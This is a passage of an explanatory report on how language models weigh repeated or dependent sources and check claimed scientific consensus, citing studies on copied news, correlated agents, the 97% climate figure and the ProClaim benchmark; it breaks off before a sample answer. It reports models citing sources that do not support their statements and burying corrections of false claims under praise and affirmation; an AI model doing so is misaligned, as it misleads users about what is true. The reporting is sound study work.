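A model that isn't told how its sources are related can be swayed more by how often a statement appears than by who made it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. They added an invented source to each table and measured how far this shifted the models' answers. Overall, the models favored government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

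The researchers next set a government body against social media users, and gave the social media answer extra support in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | Support for the social media answer | Average shift toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One-table majority | One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Plain repetition | The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

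All 13 models favored the social media answer when given the two-table majority or plain repetition, but kept to the government's answer when given the one-table majority. They responded mainly to the repeated text. A model that counted sources would have treated the two majorities alike, since both name two users, and would have given a user no extra weight for posting the same table twice. Favoring the social media answer in the two-table case is not a mistake in itself, since two users who had checked the fact separately might reasonably outweigh one government office. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The models were fairly small, dated from 2024 and 2025, and had to pick an answer without written reasoning, so current models may do better.

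Layout can change a source's influence even when no text is repeated. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, showed four small open models 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. The words and their order stayed the same in each comparison.

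Part of this effect probably came from the additional headings and labels that four records need. A stricter version kept the headings and labels the same and varied only how many slots contained text. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but had the same direction in all 16 comparisons. However, when Liu and colleagues wrote up one invented marketing campaign in four styles, spreading the text over four records helped the campaign with three models and hurt it with Mistral-7B. Retrieval software often cuts long pages into passages before passing them to a model, which can make one page look like several sources.

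### Copied news

News outlets reprint the same text so often that a search can easily return one report several times. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets and found one for 18.9% of them. The true share must be higher, since their sample held only about 28% of the archive. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were the same agency story printed by both outlets, and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Most of the others were syndicated pieces, press releases or false matches.

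The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had little evidence beyond the reports themselves. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting because a language model can reword an article in seconds.

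Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Models should treat such reports as a single report, but none of the four did. Llama 3.2 and phi4 barely changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% after one report with no note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

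Removing the copies before the model sees them works better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used software to give the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from roughly 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Reworded copies are harder to find. Comparing the text linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. A better test measures how many of the names, numbers and dates in the later article are missing from the earlier one, since a rewrite usually introduces few new ones. It identified 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But journalists who work from the same press release usually add details of their own, and the test identified only 17%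 of articles that shared a source like this. It also can't detect outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other.

No test based only on the text can always tell independent agreement from repetition, as Bara proves with a simple case. Two reports, each right 70% of the time, agree. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that they are right is 0.70, but if they are independent, it is about 0.845. Because the wording can be identical in both cases, any rule that uses only the words must give both the same probability, which will be off by at least 0.07 in at least one of them.

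### Agents that share a document or a model

Bara calls a report that adds no information to those already received an *epistemic Sybil*, after the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. Honest systems can produce such reports too. In one experiment, a small language model read a short memo and worked out a fictional company's quarterly revenue, up to 32 times per memo. A program then pooled the answers as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained the figure 94% of the time with one answer, but only 26% of the time with 32. The problem disappeared when 16 answers came from 16 separate memos.

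The memo was inaccurate, and the model also tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Bara estimates the correlation between its reading errors at 0.72. Including the memo's own error raises the overall correlation to about 0.81. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the 32 answers were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Agents can also make the same errors without having read the same document. If they run on the same model, they have learned the same facts and mistakes. Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different developers.

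This is one reason why groups of models agree more often than groups of people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, started from recorded discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each agent the answer that a matching human participant had given before the discussion, as its starting belief. Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching groups of agents, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

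Hiding the agents' messages from one another helps show why they agreed. In chat mode, this reduced full agreement from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement came from agents following what the others wrote. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents reached the same answer separately, presumably because they were copies of one model working on the same puzzle.

The reasoning agents' agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the usual version of the puzzle, they agreed on the correct cards in 84% of groups and on wrong ones in 12%. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Almost all the groups still reached full agreement, but only 24.7% agreed on the correct cards and 74% on wrong ones. A unanimous answer was therefore right about 88% of the time on the usual version and 25% of the time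 on the version with words, and someone who knew only that all the agents agreed could not have told which version they had been given.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, consider agents that judge items through the same internal representation, which may or may not track the truth. The agents would agree in the same pattern either way, so no amount of agreement can show that they are right, even if more agents are added. Showing that requires checking some of their answers. If a language model reads in its context that all agents agree, and those agents run on one model and have read the same material, it should give the claim little more weight than one agent's answer.

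Counting agents that share a base model as roughly one vote can make a group's answers more accurate. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested this with 13 agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Six of the agents ran on Llama 3.2 and were right less than half the time, but they often outvoted four much better agents that ran on Qwen 2.5. Giving each base model about one vote in total raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions, and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions.

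In smaller groups drawn at random from the same agents, the discount helped in 98% of cases when the largest family of agents was not the most accurate. When it was the most accurate, the discount hurt in 84% of cases, because it took votes away from the agents most likely to be right. Berti-Equille found no way to tell which situation applies without some known answers. With 20 known answers, it was better to pick the best agent, which scored 80.5%. Correcting for dependence prevents double counting, but the system still needs an estimate of how reliable each source is.

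### A procedure for weighing agreeing reports

A model or the software around it should begin by tracing each report to its origin. On a web page, useful clues include an agency credit, a cited study, a press release, and quotations that also appear elsewhere. For agents, the system's logs are better evidence than the messages because they can show which documents an agent read, which model it ran on, and whether it saw the other answers before giving its own. When a page reports that nine experts agree, it helps to know whether they analyzed separate data or signed one statement.

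The next step is to group the reports by where their evidence for the claim in question came from. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. The software can then remove exact copies, keep any additional facts, and pass each group to the model as one record.

Within a group, the discount should depend on how closely the reports are related. Verbatim copies add nothing, but reports by people who worked separately from the same source add some evidence. The formula gives a rough value for how much, once someone has estimated ρ. That estimate is usually a guess, so it helps to try a low and a high value. If the answer changes, the model should look for more evidence about where the reports came from or give a less certain answer. It should also assume some dependence between reports whose origins it can't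 trace.

Whether sources are independent can matter a lot, as the migraine drug from the previous section shows. Before reading anything, the model gave a probability of about 6% that neurologists agreed the drug works, and one careless page raised this to about 9%. Seven equally careless pages asserting the consensus would raise it to 69% if they were independent.

Tracing the seven pages shows that four carry the same agency story, two are by reporters who each interviewed the same professor, and one has a separate source. The four copies count as one report. With a ρ of 0.6, the two interviews count as 2/1.6, or 1.25. Together, the seven pages count as 3.25 independent ones, and the probability that the consensus exists is only about 25%. The probability that the drug works rises from 5% to 14%, instead of to 36%. If the agency story also came from that professor, the seven pages count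 as about 2.4 independent ones, and the probability of a consensus falls to 17%.

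## Checking whether a consensus exists

If all seven pages about the migraine drug trace back to one professor, counting them won't show what neurologists think. A model with a search tool can look for better evidence, such as a survey of neurologists or their professional society's guidelines.

### How people measure agreement

The most direct method is to survey the experts. The result depends on who receives the questions, who replies, and how they interpret the questions. Researchers can also count the published papers that support or reject a statement. This measures papers instead of people, so it gives more weight to scientists who publish more.

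In a systematic review, researchers follow a fixed method to collect every study they can find on a question and assess how good the studies are. The review shows what the evidence supports, which is usually close to what experts believe but can differ. The US National Academies distinguish how well reviewers did this work from how well they described it, and a clearly written review may still rest on a careless search.

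Academies and assessment bodies also publish statements on behalf of a field. In 2013, for example, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, stated with 95% confidence that humans had caused most of the surface warming of the past half century. Such statements are easy to find and quote, but the experts behind them may have hidden a disagreement. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, describes how leading geneticists signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation in 1956 while disagreeing about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the question, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

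### Where the 97% figure comes from

The best-known measurement of a consensus is a count of papers by Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They took 11,944 abstracts that matched "global climate change" or "global warming" from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers rated each abstract on a seven-point scale, from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. According to Skeptical Science, the website that ran the project, two people rated each abstract, and a third settled any disagreement the two could not resolve.

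| Rating | Abstracts |
|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |
| Uncertain about the cause | 40 |
| Rejects human-caused warming | 78 |

Cook and colleagues left out the abstracts that took no position, which gives a consensus of 3,896 out of 4,014, or 97.1%. As a check, they emailed more than 8,500 authors and asked them to rate their own papers. About 1,200 replied, and 97.2% of their papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. The low response rate makes this weaker support than it looks, but the replies help explain the 7,930 abstracts that took no position. Authors who replied rated 55% of the full papers behind such abstracts as endorsements.

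In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, the economist Richard Tol (2014) attacked the result, arguing that the sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, and that the ratings were poor. He recalculated the consensus as 91% by assuming that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong and that the errors followed much the same pattern in every category.

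This assumption moves 293 abstracts without a position into the rejections, which originally numbered 78, because so many abstracts take no position. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014), Cook and colleagues point out that the raters' actual disagreements followed a very different pattern, with only 1.8% of the disputes over abstracts without a position ending in a rejection. With the observed pattern, the same error rate leaves the consensus within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

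The reply is convincing on the 91% figure but weaker on the sample, where its main objection is that Tol never showed how much the problems would change the result. A later critique, *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, raises the question of how the project kept its raters independent of one another. None of these criticisms undermines the claim that the great majority of the literature agrees, and Tol himself wrote that he had very little reason to doubt the consensus.

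### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

A real consensus can still be wrong. Miller argues that an outsider may take agreement as a sign that a group knows something only when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. The main alternatives are luck, a bias or misleading evidence that affects the whole group, and a decision to present a united front, as the geneticists did. He proposes three conditions that together make these alternatives unlikely.

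Social calibration requires that the members share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. The consensus document of the UN's 1994 population conference in Cairo arguably fails this test, because governments could sign it while interpreting "family planning" and "women's empowerment" differently.

Miller's condition of *apparent consilience of evidence* requires that several kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion and that the group not ignore evidence against it. Miller asks only for apparent agreement because scientists have several defensible methods of combining evidence, and these can give different results for the same studies.

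*Social diversity.* The agreement must include people with different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of several kinds. If tobacco companies turned out to have helped fund all the studies, the money would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

All three conditions are matters of degree. Diversity is the most disputed, because science produced good theories during centuries when it excluded most of humanity. Miller replies that some scientific agreements from that period deserved less trust than they got, since the excluded people might have thought of alternatives.

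Even a large and varied group can agree on a falsehood, because its members' biases sometimes favor the same conclusion instead of cancelling out. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid causes stomach ulcers, when the usual cause is a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. Each of these made doctors more likely to agree on the acid theory even if it was false, which lowered the likelihood ratio of their agreement.

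### A procedure for a model with search

The following steps use the claim "97% of scientists agree that humans cause most global warming" as an example.

1. **Restate the claim precisely.** Cook and colleagues counted abstracts, not scientists, and only those that took a position. Most of the endorsements also don't say how much of the warming is due to humans. Just 64 abstracts stated explicitly that humans cause most of it, and nine explicitly rejected this. Skeptical Science separates the two claims, and the IPCC's statement is much better support for the stronger one.
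2. **Name who would count as an expert.** The model should do this before it searches, or it may settle on whichever group gives a clear answer. For this claim, the experts are people who publish research on the climate. For the migraine drug, they are neurologists and the researchers who run trials, not doctors in general.
3. **Find the body or review that would record the agreement.** This might be the IPCC, a medical society's guideline, a systematic review or a database that specialists maintain. Searching for that source by name works better than searching for the wording of the claim, which tends to return pages that repeat it.
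4. **Open the cited source.** The model should check that the source exists and says what the claim attributes to it. A page that turned the IPCC's 95% confidence into "95% of scientists" would be citing a real report for something it doesn't contain.
5. **Look for dissent and for the date.** A query written from an opponent's point of view helps here. Finding some dissent doesn't settle the matter. Miller notes that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and that there is a consensus all the same. The date matters because a page from 1975 could correctly report that doctors blamed ulcers on acid.
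6. **Decide or abstain.** The search may confirm the claim, confirm only a weaker version, show that experts are divided, or find too little to tell. If it confirms the consensus, the model can use the likelihood ratio for a verified consensus, adjusted for how well the agreement meets Miller's conditions.

The third step fails when nobody has written a review or statement. The model must then piece the consensus together from individual papers.

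### ProClaim

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can verify claims of scientific consensus. The researchers built a dataset of 718 claims, ProClaim-eval, from five expert-maintained databases.

| Database and number of claims | Subject | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB, 305 | Pairs of molecules that carry signals between cells | 184 that curators added in 2025, with at least two supporting publications | 121 from the 2020 release that curators later rejected |
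| ExTRI, 125 | Proteins that switch genes on or off | 49 on which at least five papers agree | 76 for which every sentence in the database denies the effect |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive, 102 | Planets around other stars | 55 that astronomers confirmed in 2024 or later | 47 that they refuted or found to be false positives |
| SIGNOR, 101 | Proteins that activate or inhibit other proteins | 38 that experts judged correct | 63 that curators removed, or correct ones with the effect reversed |
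| NUBASE, 85 | Longer-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 77 measured states, discovered in 2015 or later | 8 that physicists reported and later disproved |

The labels record the decisions of database curators, which are a reasonable substitute for expert opinion but a looser measure than a survey. Two publications are a low threshold for a consensus, and most of the false ExTRI claims rest on a single paper. To make memory less useful, the researchers removed many claims that a small model answered correctly all five times without searching.

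Their agent is also called ProClaim. Its main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, divides the claim into simpler parts and searches two catalogs of research papers, PubMed and Semantic Scholar (only Semantic Scholar for claims about planets and nuclei). A smaller model reads each paper and extracts the facts that bear on the claim, marking each as supporting, refuting or neutral. The software stores these facts, along with their source papers, in a file outside the main model's context. The agent reads the file to decide what to search for next, and eventually answers SUPPORT, REFUTE or UNCERTAIN.

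After each round, a small neural network scores the stored record between 0 and 1, using features such as the number of papers, how closely they match the claim and how much they conflict. The agent stops at a score of 0.8 or after four rounds. The researchers trained the network on 279 claims from a different dataset, marking a record as insufficient if its papers were irrelevant or evenly split. A high score means that the papers look relevant and mostly agree, but some may repeat each other, so software would still need to group them by origin.

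Both parts of the design helped in tests on 200 of the claims. With the same papers, Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the labels 77% of the time when it read the stored facts, 70% when it read the full texts and 65% when it read the abstracts. Agreement was also 77% with the stopping rule, compared with 65% with an instruction to use all four rounds. Asking Sonnet 4.6 whether there was enough evidence worked about as well as the trained network, so the network's main advantage is its small size.

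The researchers compared ProClaim with Claude Code and Codex, the general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three ran on Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning mode off and had the same paper-search tools but no web search. Each cell gives the percentages of claims that the agent got right, abstained on and got wrong, in that order. The last percentage is what remains after the first two, so it includes any failed runs.

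| Subset | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | 78 / 5 / 17 | 74 / 5 / 21 | 74 / 3 / 23 |
| ExTRI | 72 / 14 / 14 | 82 / 10 / 8 | 79 / 10 / 11 |
| NASA | 66 / 14 / 20 | 55 / 33 / 12 | 57 / 28 / 15 |
| SIGNOR | 80 / 12 / 8 | 83 / 4 / 13 | 86 / 4 / 10 |
| NUBASE | 52 / 36 / 12 | 22 / 65 / 13 | 19 / 59 / 22 |

Overall, ProClaim was right on 73% of the claims and the general agents on 68% each. Without the 85 NUBASE claims, that lead shrinks to less than 1.5 points. The general agents do better on both ExTRI and SIGNOR.

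The scoring also counts an abstention as a failure. ProClaim and Claude Code were each wrong on about 15% of all claims, so ProClaim's advantage comes almost entirely from abstaining less. On the planets, ProClaim gave more right answers than Claude Code but also more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

### Mistaking silence for refutation

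Before testing the agents, Ai and colleagues tried two simpler methods on the 406 ConnectomeDB and SIGNOR claims. When Sonnet 4.6 read one abstract that experts had cited for the claim, it agreed with the labels 60.3% of the time. When it read five abstracts from a search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both cases it answered REFUTE too often because it treated not finding support as evidence that the claim was false.

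On the nuclear claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash read five abstracts per claim, abstained on only 2% of the claims and was right on 18%. Since 77 of the 85 claims are true, its published scores imply that it labeled almost every claim refuted, getting all eight false claims right but only about seven of the true ones.

The instructions probably contributed, because they told every system to answer REFUTE both when the papers contradicted the claim and when a "thorough search" found nothing to support it. A model given five abstracts has no good way to tell how thorough the search was. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which used an earlier version of the dataset with 419 claims, describes UNCERTAIN as the verdict for insufficient evidence, which is a safer definition. It also attributes much of the system's performance to its search tool, since a single prompt could turn the evidence it found into a verdict.

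The climate abstracts show why silence is poor evidence against a consensus. About two thirds of them took no position on a question the field had largely settled. Someone who read five at random would find no endorsement about 14% of the time, and anyone who counted silence as doubt would put the consensus at 33%.

A model should therefore report "the literature contradicts this" and "the search found nothing" as different results. As with gaps in a model's memory, how much a failed search counts as evidence depends on where the model looked. A missing entry in the NASA archive is strong evidence against the claim that astronomers confirmed a planet years ago, while five abstracts that don't mention the planet are almost no evidence.

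### Whether the cited source supports the claim

Opening a source helps only if the model reports it correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited research reports on questions from a set of 130. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the statement that cited it. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

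More searching lowered the share of statements that their citations supported. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, and the test was strict. The language model that judged the statements failed any whose support was absent or uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Other methods give higher figures, such as the 78% to 94% citation accuracy on a benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Either way, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page contains the claimed consensus.

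*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors enter three open-source research systems, in which some agents read web pages and others combine their notes into a report. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences tested. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The agent that wrote AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. It often dropped or misplaced citations for statements that its notes supported.

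The researchers raised the share of properly supported statements by 5% by telling the writing agent not to use uncited information and by replacing the rewritten notes with passages from the sources. For a consensus claim, this means the model reads each source separately and keeps the exact sentence about what experts think, with its link, until it writes its answer.

### When a check is worth its cost

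Checking whether a consensus exists is worthwhile only if the result could change the model's answer. The invented figures for the migraine drug show when that happens. The table compares the model's chance of answering correctly if it relies on the source's claim with its chance if it first finds out for certain whether the consensus exists.

| Probability that the drug works, beforehand | Careful source | Careless source |
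|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.0% → 69.5% | 93.3% → 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.0% → 93.3% | 57.9% → 81.4% |

The check helps most when the model has no strong view of its own and the source is careless. It helps very little at a prior of 0.05, because even a verified consensus only raises the probability to 0.51. At a prior of 0.001, it can't change the answer. These figures weight every mistake equally. A gain of one or two points may justify a long search if the user is about to take the drug, but may not justify any search for a trivia question.

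Token use varies just as widely. In the tests by Ai and colleagues, reading five abstracts took about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim. Claude Code averaged between 134,000 and 643,000 tokens, depending on the subset, and ProClaim's main model between 612,000 and 1.16 million, although much of that was repeated text that is cheaper to process. It makes sense to first open the page that the claim cites and then look up the body that would record the agreement, because these checks use few tokens. The researchers limited their agents to searching for papers, and on the nuclear claims each agent read more than half a million tokens per claim when one look at the NUBASE table would have given the answer.

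## What the model should say when a claimed consensus is doubtful

When a search leaves a claimed consensus in doubt, the user still needs an answer. Users see the answer's wording but not the probabilities behind it, so a model can weigh a claim correctly and still mislead them.

### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a description of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, admit when it doesn't know something, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

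This rule allows Claude to depart from official positions, but those positions can still be strong evidence. A health agency's view of a drug is often the best evidence available, so a model that gives it proper weight will usually reach a similar conclusion. The rule doesn't define a "good reason" to disagree.

Anthropic's stricter rules on wording forbid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate someone. They also forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If a model knows of only one professor who recommends the migraine drug, saying "the drug has support among neurologists" would probably break the second rule.

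On contested political topics such as abortion, Anthropic wants Claude to discuss the arguments but by default keep its own opinions to itself. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes related guidance that Claude should lean toward balanced information on political questions. Since Anthropic also says that Claude may call some things false, Claude shouldn't be reticent about every fact that politicians dispute. For example, it can say that humans are warming the climate, which is well documented, while keeping its opinion on carbon taxes to itself.

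OpenAI rewrote its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the five values that now organize the rules. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. In medicine those norms usually favor official guidelines, so the value of care may give those guidelines some extra weight.

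A false consensus claim is often a premise of the user's question, as in "Since neurologists agree that this drug works, what dose should I ask for?" According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October rewrite of the Model Spec with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. A doubtful consensus is usually a difficult case, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

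The developers' guidance on documents and tool outputs is partly about authority and intentions, which don't settle whether a statement is true. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The 2026 version of OpenAI's guidance adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", which Newsroom America says explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidelines on weighing search results of differing reliability, which would be the most relevant guidance here. But it also says it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders may not be able to see these.

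Both companies therefore want a model to be honest about its uncertainty, and Anthropic explicitly allows it to disagree with official bodies. These principles don't give a likelihood ratio for a health ministry's statement, and a given model may not live up to them. Anthropic acknowledges in the online edition of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always reflect them.

### Whether to follow official positions

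The main argument for following recognized bodies is that people can hold them to account. When a medical society issues a guideline on a drug, anyone can read it, find out who wrote it and which studies they used, and object in public. It is much harder to find out why a model reached its own view of the drug. A model's mistakes also spread further than a doctor's, because it may give the same wrong answer to millions of people. For this reason, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views.

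A model that is usually right can still be wrong in most of its disagreements with a more reliable source. Suppose an official body is right on 950 of 1,000 yes/no questions, a model is right on 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 140 questions, and the body is right on 95 of these. If the model always preferred its own answer, it would be wrong in about two thirds of the disagreements.

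One argument for following the evidence is that institutions make mistakes and correct them slowly. A model that repeated official medical opinion in 1975 would have told patients that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. Even a careful committee needs time to revise a guideline, so its current advice may not reflect a trial published last month. The argument about scale also applies to deference, because a model that repeats an institution's mistake spreads it to the same millions of people. If models only repeat official positions, their agreement adds no evidence, like the agreement of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

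A model doesn't have to overrule the body every time they disagree. Suppose it does so only on the 25 of those 140 questions where its evidence is strongest, and is right on 20 of the 25. It would then answer 965 of the 1,000 questions correctly, more than either the body or the model would alone. Lackey made the same point about patients and doctors.

Supporters of official positions can reply that a model may be bad at recognizing those 25 questions. It may be most confident when someone has deceived it. Single invented news articles reversed most of Zhang and Stadie's forecasts, which suggests that deceiving a model can be easy. Developers can test this by giving a model old guidelines, along with the evidence available at the time, and checking whether it disagrees mainly with those that experts later reversed. The reversals should date from after the model's training, or the model may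 remember them.

"Follow the official position" can also be an unclear instruction. Two countries' health agencies may disagree. An agency may decline to recommend a drug because it costs too much, which is little evidence of whether the drug works. A body may also appear united when its members disagree in private, as the geneticists' report of 1956 shows.

Until tests show that a model can identify an expert body's mistakes, it should normally accept the body's position on factual questions within its field. It should depart from it only when it can point to specific evidence the body probably hasn't considered, such as a later trial or the retraction of a study the body relied on. Grundmann's conditions for pre-emption allow this exception, because the model then has evidence the body lacks. Disagreeing with how the body interpreted evidence it has already examined is much riskier.

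In a written answer, the model can report both views: "The society's 2023 guideline advises against this drug. A larger trial published this year found that it works, and the society hasn't responded yet." The reader can then check both statements. An agent that has to act, for example by filling in a prescription form, can't follow both, so it should follow the guideline or ask the person responsible.

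### How clearly models correct false statements

Even when a model concludes that a statement is false, the user may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied this problem in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into statements by filling in each possible answer, so every question gave one true statement and three false ones. They used 179 questions in each language, which gave 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

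The same statement appeared in three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Who the user claims to be | What the user asks for | Where the statement supposedly came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Not stated | Whether the statement is true | Not stated |
| Novice | A student preparing for an exam | Search terms or study resources related to the statement | A textbook, a teacher, a friend, the internet or no stated source |
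| Expert | A professor of the subject | Academic papers related to the statement | The professor's own research, a colleague, a friend, the internet or no stated source |

The novice and expert prompts resemble many real uses of a consensus claim, since the user treats the statement as true and asks for something else. They vary both the user's standing and the source's. These can affect a model differently, so they need separate tests.

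Gemini 3.5 Flash marked four types of phrases in the answers: explicit refutation of the statement ("is false"), indirect pushback that softens or qualifies the correction ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise for the statement ("excellent and insightful"), and confirmation of it ("validates your finding"). The researchers checked the model's labels against those of native speakers.

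Across the novice and expert prompts, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses. When they pushed back, they typically refuted the claim explicitly less than half the time, so they clearly said that something was wrong in only about a third of all responses or fewer. They also pushed back less on a statement attributed to a textbook than on one attributed to a friend. Some extra caution in correcting a textbook is reasonable because textbooks are usually right, but a model that has become less certain should say so instead of wording its correction more gently.

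The researchers call a correction ambiguous when it is indirect or mixed with affirmation. Overall, 29.4% of the responses to students and professors contained both pushback and affirmation, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. The affirmation usually came first. Corrections were also easy to miss because the responses averaged 46.7 lines and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

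Another problem with the phrase "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" is that it is itself a vague consensus claim. It implies that expert opinion is changing without identifying the experts or giving any evidence. A model that writes this to be polite may have made up the change.

To test whether such corrections work, the researchers ran an experiment with 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant rated the accuracy of false statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a model's response. Each response either refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly, or only affirmed it. To hide the experiment's purpose, the researchers also asked participants to pick out useful search terms.

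Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more doubtful of the false statements, and even that was far from fully effective. The table shows how often participants rated the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the response.

| Response | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

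This is what the researchers call ineffective correction, where a model disagrees with a false statement but many readers still believe it or remain unsure. Among Chinese speakers, however, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings. If participants were split evenly across the three languages and four conditions, each group had only about 25 people, so a larger study is needed to test this difference. The participants were also paid workers. Students with an exam to pass might have read the responses more carefully or looked the statements up.

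The researchers also tried starting each response with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. This made models push back more often, and in English some of them did so as often as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. It also made models wrongly correct some true statements, so a developer who uses this method should test it on real consensuses as well as invented ones.

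### What a good answer contains

The exam statements were definitely false, so the right response was to say so. A doubtful consensus often calls for a less certain conclusion, but the model can still state it directly. Suppose a user pastes an article which says that neurologists agree a new drug prevents migraines, and asks whether it works. The model finds the seven pages from the earlier example, in which the drug had a 5% chance of working beforehand and a 14% chance after the model had traced the pages to their sources. A good answer might read:

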